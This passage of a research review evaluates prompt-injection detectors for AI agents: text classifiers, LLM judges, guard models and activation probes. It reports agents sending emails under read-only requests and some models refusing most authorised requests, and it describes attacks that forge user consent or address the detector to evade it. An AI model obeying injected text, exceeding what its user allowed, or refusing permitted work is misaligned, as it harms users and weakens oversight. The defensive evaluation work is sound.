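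Across all three detectors, Biswas found that the missed attacks had mean scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. If a developer had a person review every text with a middling score, the reviewer would never see these attacks.

The usual way to check whether scores are trustworthy is *calibration*. A detector is well calibrated if, among texts with a score of 0.2, about 20% really are attacks. To measure this, researchers sort the texts into bins by score, compare the mean score in each bin with the actual share of attacks, and average the differences:

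$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{mean score}_b - \text{share of attacks}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of texts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Because the calculation pools attacks with harmless texts, the calibration error can be low even when the detector misses every attack. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.01 to each of 1,000 documents, of which 10 contain an injection. The calibration error is zero because the score matches the 1% of documents that are attacks. But any threshold above 0.01 misses all ten, with a severity of 0.99.

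Biswas proves a general version of this. If a detector gives near-zero scores to $m$ attacks among $N$ texts, those misses add at most $m/N$ to the pooled error. As attacks become rarer, this contribution approaches zero, but the misses are no less severe.

On the documents with harmful instructions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 did only slightly better than a detector that gives every document a score of zero. Its pooled error was 0.062, while the all-zero detector would have had an error of 60/838, or 0.072, because 60 of the 838 documents were attacks. On the behaviour-changing instructions, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.162 for the all-zero detector.

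Biswas also calculates the calibration error on the attacks alone, which was 0.907 for the harmful instructions. Since every item in that calculation is an attack, the error is just 1 minus the mean score, which was 0.093. This is not a calibration error in the ordinary sense, because even a perfectly calibrated detector would have a high value if it could not tell attacks from harmless texts and scored everything at the base rate.

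Recalibrating the scores does not help with texts that a detector has ranked wrongly. Shire and Kim applied temperature scaling, which makes scores less extreme without changing their order, to a classifier they had trained. This cut the calibration error from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but the classifier still flagged 38% of harmless prompts on security-related topics, the same as before. In one training run, nearly a third of these prompts scored at least 0.9, so they were not borderline cases.

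### An LLM judge with the wrong threshold

Biswas also tested an LLM judge by asking Qwen2.5-7B whether each text contained a prompt injection. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the model's next token. Biswas used typed prompts to set the threshold, as with the classifiers.

The judge missed 8% of jailbreaks, 31% of direct injections, 47% of harmful instructions in documents, and 80.5% of behaviour-changing instructions in documents. Its AUROC on the last group was 0.909, so it ranked those documents well, whereas ProtectAI-v2 failed because it ranked them badly. The judge missed so many because nearly all its scores were below the threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, which leaves room to lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

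Biswas attributes the misses purely to threshold placement but does not report the judge's miss rate with a threshold set on documents. It is therefore unclear how many more injections the judge would catch with such a threshold, since a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a 1% FPR.

The wording of the judge's prompt can matter as much as the threshold. Fomin gave another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, four different prompts for the same task:

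| Prompt for the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last prompt would be useless for an email agent, because it made the judge flag 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. Mentioning indirect injection improved both figures compared with the plain question. A fifth prompt, which asked the model to reason first, never produced a readable verdict on the attacks because the output ended too early. These judges output only yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust afterwards.

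Unlike a classifier, a judge can also follow instructions in the text it is checking. When Biswas added a sentence addressed to the detector to about 210 malicious texts, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. ProtectAI-v2 and Prompt Guard 2 each caught over 100 more attacks with the sentence added, apparently because it looked like a typical injection. Both studies used small judges, and larger current models may do better.

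### Emails that differ by one clause

The instructions in these tests were recognisable as instructions, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, studied emails that contain no command, only a false claim about what the user has authorised.

A language model wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a draft supplier agreement. The first version claims that company policy already authorises the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. The second says that an automated reply would be fine. Both versions mention an assistant or automated reply, so a detector cannot use those words to tell them apart, and neither contains typical injection phrases.

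The researchers labeled the authority-asserting emails as attacks and the neutral ones as harmless, then scored them all with both generations of Prompt Guard. The first generation had an AUROC of 0.43 and the second 0.59, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

This result is stronger evidence about Prompt Guard than about text classifiers in general. Meta describes Prompt Guard 2 as detecting explicit attempts to override instructions, and these emails contain none. A person who knew what to look for could often tell the two versions of the emails apart. A classifier trained to detect claims of prior authorisation might do so too, but the study tested neither such a classifier nor an LLM judge.

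A second experiment used the emails to test an agent with a tool for sending messages. Some simulated users asked only for a summary of their inbox, while others asked the agent to reply. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B sent an email.

| User's request | Neutral email | Authority-asserting email |
|---|---|---|
| Read or summarise only | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Reply where needed | 97.3% | 97.7% |

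With a read-only request, the agent should never have sent anything. It still sent an email about half the time when the email it read made no false claim, and the claim added only four percentage points. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, with rates of 85.1% and 88.2%. So these models sent unauthorised emails mainly because they did not respect the limits of the user's request, and the false claim was a minor cause.

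### Judging an email by what the user authorised

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some injections cannot be recognised from the text alone. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on its sender, recipient, subject and type, and on the conditions under which it is shared. They extend the theory to an agent's actions. An attacker can misstate one of these facts, such as whether the user has consented, to make a forbidden action look appropriate.

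An email requesting a travel refund might say that the department head has approved it. If the department head did approve it, the agent should perhaps process the refund. If not, the email is an attack, even though the wording may be identical. Suppose the agent can't check the claim and processes the refund with probability $p$. It helps an attacker with probability $p$ if the claim is false, and lets down an honest colleague with probability $1 - p$ if it is true. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

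A filter that reads only the email can't tell whether the agent should reply to it. One user might ask for a summary of the contracts inbox, and another might ask the agent to acknowledge every contract in it. A reply would be wrong for the first user and right for the second, but the filter receives identical text in both cases. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) proves that no rule based on the text alone can get both cases right when the policy that distinguishes them isn't visible. In the paper's 128 test cases, a fixed answer was correct in 64, and consulting the policy was correct in all 128. The cases were built to illustrate the proof, so these numbers don't measure how a real detector performs.

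Some of Biswas's examples have the same ambiguity. An instruction to translate the answer is an ordinary request when it comes from the user and an injection when it comes from a stranger. Biswas removed book recommendations from the test set as harmless but kept translations as attacks, although their wording doesn't justify treating them differently.

The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem applies only if a legitimate case and an attack look exactly alike to the agent, and that they have not shown such pairs exist in every deployment. Checking the sender's identity, consulting the company's records or asking the user can distinguish the two. The checks on senders and hidden text in the previous section can also help distinguish them, since legitimate senders rarely write to an assistant in invisible characters.

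Many attacks are also less subtle than these emails. The same study tested Llama 3.3 70B on 4,300 injections that people had written for LLMail-Inject, a public contest in attacking an email assistant. When asked to report anything suspicious, the model flagged 89.8% of them, though the paper gives no false-positive rate. SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. Neither model sent an email in this test.

A filter can also be useful without deciding whether an action is authorised. It could flag every email that claims to say what the user wants, and have the agent ask the user before acting. The number of needless questions would depend on how often honest senders write such things, which none of these studies measured. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It describes indirect injection as a way to bypass authorisation, and argues that filtering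 text treats only the symptom, while limiting what the agent may do addresses only part of the cause.

Giving the detector or agent the user's request, as some action verifiers do, removes some ambiguity but not all of it, because users often describe what they want loosely. In 300 scenarios by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something else. Three frontier models carried out this other request in 30% to 36% of cases. When the agent had first seen some legitimate requests from the colleague, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

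An attacker can also forge evidence of the user's consent. In another of their experiments, a language model wrote emails to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message that its user had not authorised, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, with up to 45 attempts at each, even though the agent had the user's real instructions in its context. The original emails had succeeded in under 1%. Information about what the user wants therefore helps only if the agent can tell that it came from the user.

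Even reliable information does not guarantee a correct decision. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, that are identical unless the model also receives the authorisation details. Without those details, the models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They carried out only the authorised request in 5.8% and only the unauthorised one in 4.6%, about what random variation would produce.

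With the details, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 64.4% of pairs right. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and two other models erred mostly by being too cautious, refusing at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completing only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Some refusals cited the sensitivity of the data, even though the user had permission to access it. Grok 4.20 had the opposite problem, completing 79% of authorised requests but refusing only 32% of unauthorised ones.

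## Text classifiers that screen what an agent's tools return

A small text classifier cannot check what the user authorised, but it needs little enough compute to run on every tool output. Liu tested fifteen such classifiers on text returned by agents' tools. In simulated agent tasks, the best caught most of the injections with almost no false alarms, while the worst would have stopped nearly every task even without an attack. A high score on one benchmark did not reliably predict a high score on another.

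### From tool output to decision

The classifier scores each tool output before the agent reads it. If the score reaches the threshold, the surrounding software either drops the output or stops the task to ask a person. A false alarm disrupts the task in both cases. For example, an agent that never receives the day's calendar can't tell the user what is in it.

Many tool outputs are too long to classify in one pass. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. If the segments don't overlap, a boundary can split an injection. Sheltron, a small detector for agents released in 2026, uses overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. Each window starts 768 tokens after the previous one, so any injection of up to about 256 tokens falls entirely inside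 at least one window.

The software then uses the highest window score as the score of the whole output. If $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the windows and $s$ is the classifier's score for one window, then

$$\text{score} = \max_{k} \, s(w_k)$$

When a classifier scores a tool output in windows and flags the output if any window exceeds a threshold, one suspicious paragraph is enough to flag a long email. But longer outputs are also more likely to cause false alarms. If each harmless window had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless output of ten windows would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged. A developer who wants a 1% false positive rate on tool outputs therefore has to set the threshold using whole outputs, not individual windows.

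Liu ran each detector as its model card describes. Some cards give no instructions for splitting long text into windows, so for ProtectAI-v2 and several others, Liu cut the text off after 512 tokens. An injection after that point could not affect the score.

The classifiers add little delay. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU, and the smaller one takes 19. Prismor fine-tuned *prompt-guard-1.5b*, a small language model, to answer either "INJECTION" or "SAFE". It takes about 61 milliseconds per text on a different GPU, compared with 9 for ProtectAI-v2.

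Many detectors have a default threshold of 0.5. Others have one that the developer chose to meet a false-alarm target, but the threshold may miss that target on other data, as Biswas found when applying prompt thresholds to documents. NeuralTrust warns that the 1% target for its *prompt-guard-oss-small* applies only to the data used to set the threshold and is not guaranteed in production.

### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

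Liu collected the tool outputs by replaying each task's correct tool calls, with and without planted attacks. The replays without attacks produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

The main AgentDojo test used three attack wordings on 432 injected outputs and included 585 harmless ones. The τ-bench test had 584 injected outputs. For comparison, Liu ran the detectors on 2,435 injected and 1,200 clean emails, tables and programming answers from BIPIA.

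Liu's test included the most downloaded detectors on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and several released in 2026 for use with agents. Liu left out two detectors that flagged every harmless piece of software documentation. One was the Deepset classifier, which had also flagged most harmless texts in Fomin's study. The test did not include commercial detectors available only through a paid service.

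The table shows TPR at 1% FPR for four of the detectors. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024; a different Liu) introduced the first under the paper's name. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard* describes PIGuard as the detector's renamed successor, and the two return identical scores. Horizon-Labs is a 2026 classifier for text that reaches agents from untrusted sources.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
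|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. A developer who relied on BIPIA would have chosen it. At least one published comparison, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, recommended it based on BIPIA's email and table tasks and, according to Liu, concluded that it detects indirect injection effectively. The comparison acknowledged that the detectors it tested were not built for risks specific to agents.

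PIGuard scored low on AgentDojo, but it still distinguished injected outputs from harmless ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.83. At its default threshold, it flagged 73.1% of the injected outputs and 20.0% of the harmless ones. Some of those harmless outputs scored so high that a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excluded nearly all the attacks.

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of detectors, whether the same one did better on both benchmarks. The result is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. None of these differed significantly from zero, but with only fifteen detectors a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance.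 Results on one agent benchmark may still carry some information about the other. Horizon-Labs came first on both, and Wolf Defender, another 2026 detector, came second on AgentDojo (73.8%) and third on τ-bench (90.8%).

All these attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who adapted the wording to a particular detector would evade it more often.

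### What the training data explains

Two of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, have public training data. Liu searched both sets for text from the benchmarks, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. This search finds only word-for-word copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, mostly complete emails, tables and programming answers with or without an attack. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half but none from the test half. The 95.1% in the table covers only the test half. Including the training half raised the score only to 97.9%, so memorised attacks were not the main reason it was high. PIGuard was trained on the same kinds of document, with attacks from the same source inserted in the same way. About 31%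 of BIPIA's clean emails were also in the training data, which may have helped PIGuard avoid false alarms on them.

InjecAgent's 62 attacks allowed a more direct test. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of them, but as short prompts that each paired the attack with a generic task. The τ-bench test placed all 62 inside product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, and they may have been easier to detect for other reasons. But if learning an attack's wording were enough to recognise it anywhere, the first figure should have been much higher than the second.

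Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led both agent benchmarks even though Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five relevant sources of its training data. Those sources did contain many other injections inside documents and tool outputs. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that overlap in the attacks themselves matters much less.

This explanation fits PIGuard well, but the evidence from the other detectors is mixed. Horizon-Labs is also newer than PIGuard, has more parameters and can read 2,048 tokens at once, and any of these might contribute to its lead. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs too, and it caught 95.2% of injections on τ-bench but only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Meta does not mention any training on tool outputs in its model card for Prompt Guard 2, yet the model did reasonably well on both benchmarks.

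The wording of the attacks explains some of these exceptions. AgentDojo's attacks address the model directly, with an order to disregard its instructions or a notice of an important message, so they resemble the direct injections found in typed prompts. Prismor, trained only on typed prompts, caught most of AgentDojo's attacks but few of the others. Its model card lists injections inside ordinary reviews and emails as a known weakness.

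Meta's redesign of Prompt Guard had a similar effect. In Liu's test, the first version, which had a separate label for injections, caught 36.0% of BIPIA's attacks and 9.5% of AgentDojo's. The second version, which looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions, caught 10.4% of BIPIA's and 69.4% of AgentDojo's. Meta also changed the training objective to penalise the classifier for being too confident that harmless prompts are harmless, which it says improves precision on unfamiliar text. Either change could have contributed to the improvement on AgentDojo.

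The gap between the versions was much smaller in Meta's own earlier AgentDojo test, where the first prevented 67.6% of attacks and the second 81.2%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Meta allowed each detector a 3% loss of utility, while Liu allowed false alarms on 1% of outputs.

### From false alarms to blocked tasks

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation of the change, which PIGuard scores at 1.00, the highest possible. A filter with any ordinary threshold would therefore prevent the agent from finishing the task, even though there was no attack.

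The table shows how often this would happen at each detector's default threshold, given that a single false alarm blocks a task.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
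| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

An AgentDojo task has about 3.5 outputs on average. If every task had exactly that many and alarms were independent, flagging 30.1% of outputs would block

$$1 - (1 - 0.301)^{3.5} \approx 71\%$$

of tasks, which is close to the 69.1% that Liu found for ProtectAI-v2. PIGuard flagged almost as many outputs but blocked fewer tasks, so its false alarms were more concentrated in the same tasks.

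The low false positive rates are less precise than they look. Prompt Guard 2's 0.6% comes from two flagged outputs, which belonged to different tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, but a classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.9% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

False-positive rates on ordinary text did not predict these results. ProtectAI-v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so testing it on prose would have led a developer to expect few problems. The detectors' false-positive rates on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, were much more closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.67, even though the benchmarks have different authors, subjects and data formats. A developer can therefore learn something useful by testing a detector on harmless tool outputs alone, which requires no attacks and no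 LLM.

PIGuard's false alarms are surprising because Li and Liu designed it to avoid them. They had noticed that detectors flagged harmless sentences containing words common in injections, such as "ignore". They built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three of these words. Existing open detectors classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly.

To correct this bias in their own classifier, they first trained it in the usual way, then tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. No single token can be an injection, so any token it labelled as an attack revealed a bias. They had an LLM write 1,000 harmless sentences containing combinations of the mislabelled tokens and added them to the training data. The resulting classifier averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless texts and NotInject.

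This procedure corrects the classifier's reaction to single words, but not its reaction to the format of a tool output. Li and Liu added only 435 examples across 17 formats, including emails, tables, log files and JSON, and all were injections. These examples might have led the classifier to associate structured text with attacks, although they made up less than 3% of its injection examples.

### Field names, markup and source labels

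Liu tested the effect of format directly by removing the field names from AgentDojo's records and leaving the values. AgentDojo returns these records in YAML, which puts a field name before each value, such as "title" before the title of a calendar event. Without the field names, PIGuard's false positive rate in the main AgentDojo test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its true positive rate barely changed, from 73.1% to 74.3%.

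Markup had a similar effect on software documentation, which is full of HTML tables, badges and links. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of these harmless texts with the markup and 5.6% after Liu removed it. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 9.8% with the markup and 4.2% without it.

Sheltron's input includes a label for the source of the text. With the generic label "other", it flagged 28.6% of the clean AgentDojo outputs and 85.6% of the clean τ-bench ones. With the label for a tool result, these rates dropped to 10.6% and 4.4%. The labels are special tokens, so an attacker might try to forge one by putting its token in an email. The example code on Sheltron's model card prevents this by replacing any such token in the text with a neutral one before classification.

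These changes are easy improvements for anyone who uses a default threshold, but they helped detection much less at a low FPR. Without field names, PIGuard caught 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at 1% FPR, and ProtectAI-v2 caught 13.2%. The more specific source label reduced Sheltron's detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% but raised it slightly on τ-bench.

The strong effect of format also limits how far Liu's own numbers apply. Both agent benchmarks use tidy, synthetic records, while real tools return web pages, long documents and inconsistent data. Liu expects the absolute rates to differ in practice but the main relative findings to hold, such as which detectors raise too many false alarms. The τ-bench detection rates also depend on Liu's decision to put the attacks in product names. Putting them in customer reviews or messages from sellers might have favoured other detectors.

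### Judges that know the user's request

The classifiers receive only the tool output. To test whether knowing the user's task would help, Liu gave two general models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both the user's request and the output, and asked whether the output contained text meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Liu turned the answers into scores the same way Biswas did.

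| Judge | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

These are again TPRs at 1% FPR. On the agent benchmarks, the judges did better than most of the classifiers but worse than Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, which are over twenty times smaller. Llama's result on AgentDojo is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 26.6% to 75.2%) because a few high-scoring harmless outputs set the threshold. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the release of AgentDojo, so it can't have memorised the attacks.

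Liu also gave the user's request to Sheltron, which has an input segment for the user's goal. This raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its FPR on clean τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's model card does not document this use, so the classifier may not have been trained on such inputs.

These results don't show how much seeing the user's request helps a detector. The judges differ from the classifiers in size and training as well as in the information they receive, and Liu did not report results for the same judges without the request. AgentDojo's attacks are also explicit enough to recognise without knowing the task. The request should matter more for the plausible business emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied, which were not part of this test. Both judges are small by current standards, and Liu used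 them to investigate what the classifiers lack, not as a proposed defence.

### Attack goals that most detectors miss

All the attacks in the AgentDojo test are meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money or forwarding a file. BIPIA's attacks are more varied. Liu calculated detection rates separately for its five groups of attacks, with each detector's threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate on BIPIA.

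Task-irrelevant injections, which ask the model for something harmless and unrelated to the user's request, were the hardest group to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, caught 93% of them. The first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

Results for the other groups varied by detector. Sheltron caught 87% of the task-relevant injections, which change how the model answers the user's question, for example by making it reply in code. It also caught 88% of the targeted injections, such as scams, but only 16% of one of the two kinds of attack on program code. The Qwen judge caught 61% and 69% of the two kinds of code attack but only 1% of the task-relevant injections.

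The judge's prompt probably explains some of its misses. The prompt covered actions and tasks and excluded ordinary requests between people, so the judge might not have counted an instruction to change the style of an answer as an injection. Liu did not try other prompts. A broader prompt might catch more of these injections, but would probably also flag more harmless emails, because people often make requests by email.

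How much these misses matter depends on what the filter is for. An unwanted book recommendation does far less damage than an unwanted payment. But a detector that misses the recommendation may also miss a harmful request written in equally ordinary language. Liu recommends combining even the best classifiers with defences that limit what the agent can do.

### General safety models as filters

Some developers use a general safety model as a filter instead of a dedicated injection detector. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are general safety models designed mainly to identify unsafe content in chatbot conversations. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 8-billion-parameter versions of both on agents that use a command line for tasks such as fixing software and organising files. The attacks were in places such as file names, file contents, configuration files and terminal output.

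The guard model checked the text that a command had returned for attempts to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour. If the guard model flagged the text, the software replaced it with a fixed notice and let the agent continue. Nguyen and colleagues used five models as the agent and ran 20 attacks on up to ten tasks where agents were especially vulnerable.

Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. The success rate was 44.0% with Llama Guard and 43.8% with Qwen3Guard, so about three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded still did. A much simpler defence, telling the agent to follow only the user's original instruction and repeating this after every command, reduced the rate to 14.3%. With this defence, utility rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

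The comparison is not exact, because the researchers tested the repeated instruction on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five agents. They also chose the tasks for their vulnerability, so the 58.2% is far above the 19.6% average across the full benchmark. They used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether each attack had succeeded. In a sample that people also labelled, it detected only 60% of the successful attacks, so the true success rates may be higher.

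The guard models may have done poorly partly because the texts and the question were unlike those they usually handle. An instruction in a file to upload a key or change a setting can also look like routine technical documentation and contain nothing a chat-safety model normally looks for. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the format and configuration they tested. Their comparison did not include Prompt Guard 2 or Horizon-Labs, so it is unclear whether a dedicated injection detector would have stopped more of these attacks.

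## Detectors that read the model's internal activity

Some detectors use the numbers that the agent's own model computes while processing a tool output, instead of the text itself. These numbers contain information about what the model has read, and the model has to process the text anyway. A text filter, by contrast, adds a second model that reads every tool output.

These detectors need access to the model's internals, so they suit open models and companies that run their own models. Anthropic, for example, uses them to check tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

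### From activations to a score

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list for one token at one layer, then

$$z = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

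where $p$ is the estimated probability of an injection. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples, while the LLM itself stays unchanged. Probes for agents usually read the last token before the agent's reply, when the model has processed everything in the context. The model has already computed $\mathbf{h}$ by then, so the score costs almost nothing extra.

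The idea dates from 2024, when Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, proposed using activations to detect *task drift*, meaning any departure from the user's task because of instructions in outside text. Their method, TaskTracker, reads the activations once after the model has processed only the user's request, and again after it has also processed the retrieved text. A linear probe then classifies the difference:

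$$\Delta = \mathbf{h}(\text{request and retrieved text}) - \mathbf{h}(\text{request})$$

The probes' training data consisted of harmless tasks inserted into short passages, with no malicious instructions or jailbreaks. The probes still detected both, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models tested. On a harder private collection that included long documents and synthetic emails, one probe had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.728 for the first Prompt Guard.

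The probes might just have been reacting to questions in the text. To check this, Abdelnabi and colleagues put the same questions into harmless passages as ordinary prose and into injected passages as instructions. On one model, probes on two early layers barely separated the two kinds of passage (AUROCs of 0.618 and 0.577), but probes on later layers had AUROCs of at least 0.989.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on multi-step agents, using AgentDojo runs of eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled each point where the agent was about to respond as injected if the latest tool output contained an attack. Probes on each model's best layer had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 when tested on applications, attack wordings and system prompts that were all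 absent from training. They picked that layer using the test results, so a developer who has to pick one in advance might do slightly worse.

A probe may also work without access to the agent's own model, so a small open model could monitor an agent based on a closed one. When Dong and colleagues fed other models' recorded runs through Qwen3-8B, its probe did about as well as the probes built for those models.

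### Instructions that fit the task

Tool outputs often contain legitimate instructions. For example, a grammar checker's output might include an instruction to simplify long sentences, which is what the user of a writing assistant wants. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the task, those with an instruction that fits it, and those with no instruction. The task comes from the system prompt when the detector checks a user's message, and from the user's request when it checks a tool output.

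AlignSentinel uses *attention weights*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The model computes a separate set of weights in each of its many *attention heads*. For token $i$ of the input and token $j$ of the task, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all heads into a list $\mathbf{z}_{ij}$. The better of its two versions passes each list through a small neural network $f$, averages the results over all pairs of tokens, and classifies the average:

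$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\left( W \cdot \frac{1}{|x||s|} \sum_{i,j} f(\mathbf{z}_{ij}) + b \right)$$

Here $|x|$ and $|s|$ are the numbers of tokens in the input and the task, and $\hat{y}$ gives the probability of each class.

GPT-4o wrote examples for 80 agents in eight fields, such as shopping and messaging. For each field, Jia and colleagues trained a detector on the examples for eight agents and tested it on those for the other two. The table shows average error rates across the fields, with Qwen3-8B as the model. TaskTracker and the text classifier used the same training examples as AlignSentinel. Attention Tracker is an earlier method that averages the attention of a few selected heads.

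| Detector | Direct: false positives | Direct: missed | Indirect: false positives | Indirect: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | under 1% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Attention Tracker | 1% | 80% | 9% | 15% |
| TaskTracker | 18% | 27% | 20% | 24% |
| Text classifier | 13% | 17% | 1% | 5% |
| AlignSentinel | under 1% | 0% | 0% | under 1% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports slightly higher average error rates for AlignSentinel on indirect injections, with 1% false positives and 2% missed injections. These rates may also include confusion between the two harmless classes, which accounts for most of AlignSentinel's mistakes.

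The results for direct injection are better evidence that attention helps than those for indirect injection. Many direct injections reverse a rule in the system prompt, for example by allowing infinite loops in code when the developer has forbidden them. The text classifier doesn't receive the system prompt, so it can't identify which permissions break a rule. But on indirect injections, the classifier did nearly as well as AlignSentinel without receiving the user's request, so many of the conflicting instructions must have been recognisable from their wording alone.

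AlignSentinel also did well on two benchmarks it was not trained on. It made no errors on tool outputs from IHEval, though it missed 4% to 10% of that benchmark's direct conflicts. On OpenPromptInjection, it missed at most 5% of attacks and flagged at most 6% of harmless inputs. When the researchers optimised attacks against the simpler version of the detector, its miss rate rose from zero to between 5% and 8%. But the optimised attacks succeeded against the undefended models only 17% to 20% of the time, down from 41% to 49%.

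### Shortcuts in the standard evaluation

In long agent runs, a probe can score well by detecting something other than the injection. Dong and colleagues took their harmless examples from the same attacked runs as the injected ones, before the injection arrived or after the agent had moved on. The two sets therefore also differed in how far the conversation had progressed and how much text the agent had just read. Testing on new applications does not expose this problem if the same differences exist there.

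To measure how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe the conversation, without using its wording or the model's activations. Four describe position, such as the number of messages so far, and three are text lengths. Across six open models, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, about the same as the probes. With only the position numbers, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

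Li, Fan and Zhuang had already found a similar problem in an agent that also processes images (*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, 2026). Their probe had an AUROC of 0.998, but according to Kale and Vishwanath, a classifier that used only metadata reached 1.000. The probe also failed to distinguish the injections from a scrambled control (AUROC 0.489).

Kale and Vishwanath made the test fairer by comparing each attack with harmless inputs at the same point in the same task. A *clean twin* is the same point in a run without the injection. A *look-alike* contains a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tested harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, and attacks without special formatting.

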